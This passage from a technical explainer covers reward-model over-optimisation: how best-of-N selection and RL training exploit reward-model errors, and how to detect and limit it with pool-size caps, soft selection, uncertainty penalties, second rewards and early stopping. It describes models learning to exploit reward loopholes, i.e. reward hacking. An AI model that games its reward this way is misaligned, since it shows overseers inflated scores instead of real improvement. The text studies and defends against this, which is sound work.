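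Gui and colleagues extend the analysis to target rewards with a fixed maximum. With independent normal errors, the target reward of the picks approaches that maximum as the pool grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough unless they are also independent of the target reward, which is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the target reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the target reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of target reward, but nearly all the extreme scores belong to mediocre outputs, so the average target reward of high-scoring outputs returns to 0. Gui and colleagues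 prove that if the errors are normal but their spread depends on the target reward, the target reward of the selected output approaches the level where the spread is greatest as the pool grows. Selection therefore eventually does worse than picking at random if that level is below average.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this happens for right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

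N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means are 2 apart and σ_c is 1, this N is about 3,000 for σ_w = 1.5 and about 7 for σ_w = 2. These are only rough estimates, because the formula ignores how many answers of each type there are and uses the same √(2 log N) approximation that was inaccurate for the full gap.

It is uncertain whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 chatbot responses, and found them roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. They consider light-tailed errors likely for such models, but think the errors probably depend on the target reward, which could explain why over-optimisation still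 occurs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) look for a penalty that also works with heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, they replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more strongly. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the rise in the average score if the probability of a score above t shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. Under the same condition, the highest of N scores grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ), which is √(log N) for normal scores (θ = 2) and (log N)² for θ = 1/2. Both limits apply to the score, and neither guarantees that the target reward improves.

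One set of experiments created heavy tails by raising ordinary scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their sign. This can change GRPO's advantages and the effect of a KL penalty, but it doesn't change which candidates best-of-N picks, because the ranking stays the same. The tail of the scores alone therefore can't show whether a larger pool is dangerous. In tests by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where limiting N would help, but comparing high-scoring answers directly with the truth predicted it well.

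## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

The basic test for over-optimisation compares two curves. An engineer generates many candidates for each test prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and gets an independent measure of their target reward, for example from human judges. One curve shows how the average reward-model score of the selected candidates changes with the pool size N, and the other shows their average target reward. Both curves use the same fixed set of candidates, so only selection can move them. If the first curve keeps rising after the second starts to fall, larger pools are making the selected candidates worse.

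One ranked set of candidates gives the whole curve without any new pools. Suppose a prompt has L candidates, and Uⱼ is the target reward of the one with the jth lowest full score. That candidate is the best in a random pool of N if the pool contains it and N − 1 of the j − 1 candidates below it. Gui and colleagues use this to calculate the pick's average target reward:

V(N) = sum over j of Uⱼ × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(L, N)

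where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table applies the formula to candidates A to F, with perfect screening and judges who put glossy candidate F at 5 instead of 8.

| Pool size, N | Full score of best pick | Target reward of best pick | Target reward of worst pick | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.33 | 5.33 | 3.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 7.05 | 5.55 | 3.05 | 2.50 |
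| 4 | 7.53 | 5.53 | 2.67 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 7.83 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The best pick gets worse beyond N = 3, but the worst pick keeps getting more useful as a bad example because the reward model ranks the lowest candidates correctly. A method that trains on both picks therefore needs a separate curve for each. Here, picking the best from three random candidates and the worst from all six would raise the average target gap from 3.00 to 3.55.

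### How the peak depends on the reward model's data

Human ratings of thousands of candidates per prompt would take too long, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the picks with the gold model. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and N went up to about 60,000. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

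gain = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 at N ≈ 148. Halving β would double the peak gain, but reaching it would take about 24 million candidates.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. They treat the target rewards of possible outputs as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If a reward model learns from M comparisons, they prove that the average gain in target reward is at most

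σ √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the reward model knows nothing about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of the relevant outputs among those 2M.

The limit grows very slowly with more data. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on that range of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment mainly shows that returns diminish steeply. Growth was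 still slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The theory predicts a ceiling on the average target reward but not a decline. Its reward model gives each output the target reward that the comparisons justify, so stronger selection never lowers the average. A decline requires a reward model that is overconfident about some of its highest-scoring outputs. The experiment also found each peak by using gold scores to choose the best N, which an engineer with only the proxy couldn't do.

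In this theory, data is rarely the tighter limit for one round of selection. Best-of-96 has a KL divergence of at most 3.57, so the data term is smaller only if fewer than about 17 comparisons are relevant to the prompt. Training repeats the selection many times and can reach a much larger KL divergence.

### Finding where to cap N

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate the best N directly with a method called HedgeTune. The program estimates Q(u), the average target reward at score rank u, and finds the N that satisfies

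∫ Q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side is the slope of the target-reward curve, so it is zero at a peak. In the previous section's example, one output in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest score. The pick's average target reward is 0.9 × N/(N + 1) × 0.999^N, and the slope is zero at N = 31.

HedgeTune needs target rewards for a calibration sample that covers the top of the ranking. In this example, a sample of 1,000 random outputs would have a 37% chance of containing no worthless ones. Q would then appear to rise all the way to the top, and HedgeTune would not limit N. To use the judges' time better, one could score a large set of outputs with the reward model and ask judges to rate mainly the highest-scoring ones.

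HedgeTune found the peaks in an artificial test, in which the reward model was wrong only about the highest-scoring answers to one prompt. Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% of the labels wrong, and selected from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In that experiment, when the gold score rose and then fell, they found the peak with an ordinary search over N. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and for those it was best not to select at all.

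They also state a theorem that the target reward either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point, but this doesn't hold for every target reward function, as they claim. Suppose Q is 0 for the bottom half of outputs, 1 up to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The average target reward of the chosen output rises to 0.93 at N = 6, falls to about 0.05 near N = 460, and climbs back to 0.95 by N = 30,000. Gui and colleagues prove instead that the curve can't have more turning points than Q. If Q has one peak, an engineer can safely stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't help.

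Gui and colleagues' rule for capping N uses a statistic called the *tail excess*. With 32 answers per prompt, it is the average target reward of the four highest-scoring answers minus the average target reward of all 32. They split the prompts in half and calculate the tail excess on one half. If it is negative, they cap N at the value that works best on that half. Otherwise, they leave N at 32. They then use the other half to check whether the cap helped.

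Over all 65 combinations of reward model and task, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the six combinations with a negative tail excess, where the average gain was 9.2 points. With Eurus-RM-7B on programming problems, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by N = 32. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and best-of-32 was about 17 points less accurate than a randomly chosen answer.

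Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which cases needed a cap almost as well as the tail excess did. Given one case where a cap helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess ordered them correctly 98% of the time and ranking accuracy 97%. Unlike ranking accuracy, the tail excess also shows which pool sizes are at risk.

The format of the reward model's input can also matter as much as the answers. On MATH-500, the Tulu reward model's accuracy peaked at N = 64 when it was given questions and answers. When it was given the same answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 points by N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder caused no clear decline, so the decline may come from the changed chat template rather than the missing question. The test should therefore use exactly the input format that training will use.

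Both methods apply only to the best pick. To find a cap for the worst pick, an engineer can reverse both the scores and the target rewards and repeat the calculation, as long as the labelled sample also includes low-scoring outputs.

### Making selection less extreme

*Soft best-of-N* keeps the pool but makes the choice partly random. It picks candidate i with a probability proportional to e^(βRᵢ). This β is a setting, unrelated to the fitted constant in Gao and colleagues' formula. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and R_max, the KL divergence from the original model is at most

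log(N / (1 + (N − 1) e^(−βR_max)))

For N = 96 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.98 at β = 1 and 1.94 at β = 2. For large β it approaches log 96, or 4.56, which is looser than the known bound of 3.57 for best-of-N.

They also bound the regret, the shortfall from always producing the output with the highest target reward:

√ε_β × (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R_max √(½ log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)) + (log C₂)/β

C₁ is 1 divided by the original model's chance of producing an output with the highest possible full score, and C₂ is the same quantity for the target reward. ε_β is an average of the squared reward-model errors that weights large errors more heavily as β grows, so it rises from the ordinary mean squared error towards the largest squared error. A higher β therefore increases the first term but reduces the last, so a moderate β can have a better guarantee than best-of-N.

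The bound shows the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing β. In the one-in-1,000 example, ε_β is 0.001 near β = 0, 0.028 at β = 5 and 1 for best-of-N. Because C₁ is 1,000, the bound's first term is already above 5 at β = 5, even though no target reward exceeds 0.9.

Calculating the result for the same example directly is more informative. With β = 13 and a very large pool, soft best-of-N picks a worthless output about 4% of the time and averages a target reward of 0.79. Ordinary best-of-N averages only 0.33 with N = 1,000, but 0.85 with N capped at 31. Softening makes a large pool much less dangerous, but gives up some of the benefit from outputs that the reward model scores correctly.

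Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with a judge model providing the target reward. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. In one version of Khalaf and colleagues' artificial test, the reward model was wrong about only the top 5% of answers. There, soft selection with the best β gave about 10% more target reward than best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards.

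The method doesn't require knowing which candidates have large errors, but tuning β requires a measure of the target reward. Khalaf and colleagues show that at the best β, the target reward and the score's rank are uncorrelated among the picks. The right β depends on the scale of the scores, so a reward model whose scores become less spread out during training would need a higher β. Using ranks instead of scores avoids this dependence on scale.

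A negative β makes low-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, so the same rule can soften the choice of the worst. Aminian and colleagues mention worst-of-N as the extreme case but analyse only positive values of β. Softening the choice of the worst could help for the same reason as softening the choice of the best, because an excellent answer mistakenly scored lowest would no longer be certain to become the model's example of what to avoid.

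### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Capping and softening treat all high scores alike, whereas the uncertainty penalty from Yu and colleagues is meant to target individual answers whose scores are unreliable. It lowers an answer's score when their feature-predicting network does badly on that answer, which suggests the answer is unlike those the network was trained on.

Training the network requires only prompts and the language model's own answers, with no labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

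| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On both harder sets, the most familiar answer was better than the one with the highest combined score. The reward model made selection worse there, and the penalty could only partly make up for it. It would be better not to use a reward model like this for selection on such tasks, and the basic test would have revealed the problem.

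Some of the improvement from penalising unfamiliar answers may come from formatting rather than reasoning. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On a different question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. The penalty can be useful for correcting rankings like these, but it could also reject an excellent answer that is unusual.

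A network that predicts the features too well is less useful, because it also predicts them well for strange answers. The larger networks had about half the prediction error of most of the smaller ones, but their accuracy at N = 512 was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the smaller ones. Predicting random features instead of the reward model's own also worked poorly, giving at most 75% accuracy.

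Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only for choosing the best candidate, so it is unknown how well it works for choosing the worst, which would require adding the penalty instead of subtracting it.

### Why a safe pool size doesn't make training safe

Limiting N also limits the total effect of selection when a program picks one answer for a user, because the model stays the same. In training, the model that generates each new pool has already learned from the last one, so the effect can build up over rounds even if N is limited.

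Suppose each update made the model's outputs match the best of two from the previous version. After two updates, they would match the best of four from the original model, and after ten, the best of 1,024. In the one-in-1,000 example, the average target reward would peak at 0.85 after five updates and fall to 0.32 after ten, even though no pool contained more than two candidates. Real updates are much weaker, but a training run has many more of them.

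Measurements from the start of training therefore go out of date. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work with the correlation r between the training reward and the true one on the original model's outputs. That correlation places no limit on the error for outputs that the original model never produces. For a new model that produces only outputs the original could have produced, they prove that

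target gain ≥ r × score gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (score gain)²)

The gains are in standard deviations of the original model's rewards. χ² measures how far the new model has moved, and equals the average squared probability ratio on the original model's outputs, minus 1. For best-of-N, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1. With normally distributed scores, the guarantee is positive only if r exceeds these values:

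| Best-of-N equivalent | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.76 |
| 96 | 0.93 |

A reward model with a correlation of 0.6 with the target reward would be certain to help with small changes to the model being trained, but this guarantee would end well before the model had moved as far as best-of-16. The target reward could still improve after that.

Accuracy on human preference pairs also predicts the results of training less well than those of selection. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in gold score was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO training. The most predictive test pairs for PPO combined an answer near the top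 of the ranking with one from the middle, while those for best-of-N combined an answer from the middle with a lower one. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO pushing the model further, which makes errors among high-scoring answers matter more.

If the feature-predicting network learns only from the original model's answers, the uncertainty penalty will eventually fall on every new behaviour, including real improvements. But if the network keeps learning from the current model's answers, the penalty on exploits of the reward model will shrink as the network trains on them.

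### Adding a second reward in image training

The "oily" images in DanceGRPO appeared when Xue and colleagues trained on HPS-v2.1 alone. Their remedy was to add CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. They calculate the advantage for each reward separately and add the two together:

Aᵢ = (HPSᵢ − mean HPS) / σ_HPS + (CLIPᵢ − mean CLIP) / σ_CLIP

This keeps the reward with the larger numbers from dominating. A polished image that matches its prompt poorly now gains from one term and loses from the other.

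| Model and training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | Pick-a-Pic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX, HPS only | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPS only | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |

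On FLUX, adding CLIP score to the reward cut the gain in HPS by almost half but turned a large fall in GenEval into a small rise. The rise in GenEval is better evidence of improvement than the rise in CLIP score, because the model didn't train on GenEval. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on HPS alone improved every measure. The same reward model can evidently work well for a weak generator and poorly for a strong one, so the absence of over-optimisation in an older model is little evidence that a newer one will avoid it.

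The Pick-a-Pic score, which also predicts human preferences, rose on FLUX while GenEval fell. An engineer who used the Pick-a-Pic score as the independent check would have seen no problem. A second preference model can share the first one's biases, so a check on prompt-following or object counts is more useful for detecting over-optimisation of a preference score.

A second reward helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. If two rewards have errors of equal size with correlation c, averaging them multiplies the error by √((1 + c)/2). This cuts the error by 29% if the errors are independent, but by only 5% if c = 0.8. Averaging helps in choosing the worst image as well as the best, because an image needs low scores on both rewards to get the most negative advantage.

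Human artists compared FLUX images from before and after training on 240 prompts and consistently preferred the trained versions. Li and colleagues evaluated Sol-RL with reward models rather than human ratings, so their results show that screening preserves most of the gain in reward-model scores, but not whether people would prefer the images.

The reference model is another cause of over-optimisation in image training. DiffusionNFT, the objective Sol-RL uses, belongs to a family of methods that compare the current model with a reference that follows it during training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that if the reference follows too closely, the model can drift far through small steps and learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

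One method adds a penalty for moving away from the original pretrained model, which stays fixed. The penalty adapts to the reward, allowing fast learning early on but restraining the model later, when it has more opportunity to exploit loopholes in the reward. The method also uses separate models for generating images and for the moving reference, which prevents training from becoming unstable when the reference gets too close to the current model.

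Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and on a test of legible text, then used preference scores as an independent check. They report less over-optimisation by that measure. DanceGRPO did the reverse, training on a preference score and checking with GenEval. The fixed penalty needs no information about the reward model's errors, but it also slows real improvements. Xue and colleagues found that a KL penalty made little difference in their experiments and left it out.

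### What to log and when to stop

The reward model's average score can't reveal over-optimisation by itself, because it rises whether or not the images are improving. These measurements, taken at regular checkpoints on a fixed set of test prompts and seeds, are more useful beside it:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| An independent automatic score of a different kind from the training reward | It falls while the training reward rises |
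| Human choices between the current model's images and the original model's | The current model's win rate falls |
| Human choices between the candidates that training labels best and worst | Judges agree with the labels less often |
| Spread of full scores within each pool | It shrinks, so noise has more influence on the ranking |
| Distance from the original model | It grows quickly while the independent score stays flat |
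| Screening error on regenerated candidates | It grows relative to the spread of full scores |

Asking judges to compare the labelled best and worst candidates tests both ends of the ranking at once. If judges agree with the label only half the time, the labels contain no information about the target. Having judges also compare each of the two with a random candidate from the same pool would show which end of the ranking is unreliable.

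With 100 independent human comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, which would hide a moderate decline. With 400, it is about 5 points. Automatic scoring can run at every checkpoint, while human comparisons can wait for a few planned points in training or until the automatic score falls.

A simple rule is to save every checkpoint, stop training when the independent score is below its peak by more than its margin of error at two checks in a row, and return to the peak checkpoint. Requiring two checks avoids stopping for a chance dip. Stopping is also sensible if the training reward rises while the independent score stays flat for a long time, since the model is moving further from the original without visible benefit.

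To continue past that point, the engineer needs new information about the target. One way to get it is to collect human comparisons of the current model's highest- and lowest-scoring images and retrain the reward model on them, since selection depends most on the scores of those images. The slow returns to data that Aouad and colleagues derive may not apply here, because they assume that nobody uses the rewards to choose which pairs to compare. It can also help to use a second reward with different errors, or to increase the penalty for leaving the original model, but training should restart from the checkpoint saved at the peak because the later model has already learned to exploit the old reward.

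Using the independent score to decide when to stop training makes it less independent. The checkpoint with the highest score tends to owe part of that score to luck, for the same reason that the best pick's screening score is too high. The final comparison with the original model should therefore use new prompts and judges whose ratings were not used to choose the checkpoint.
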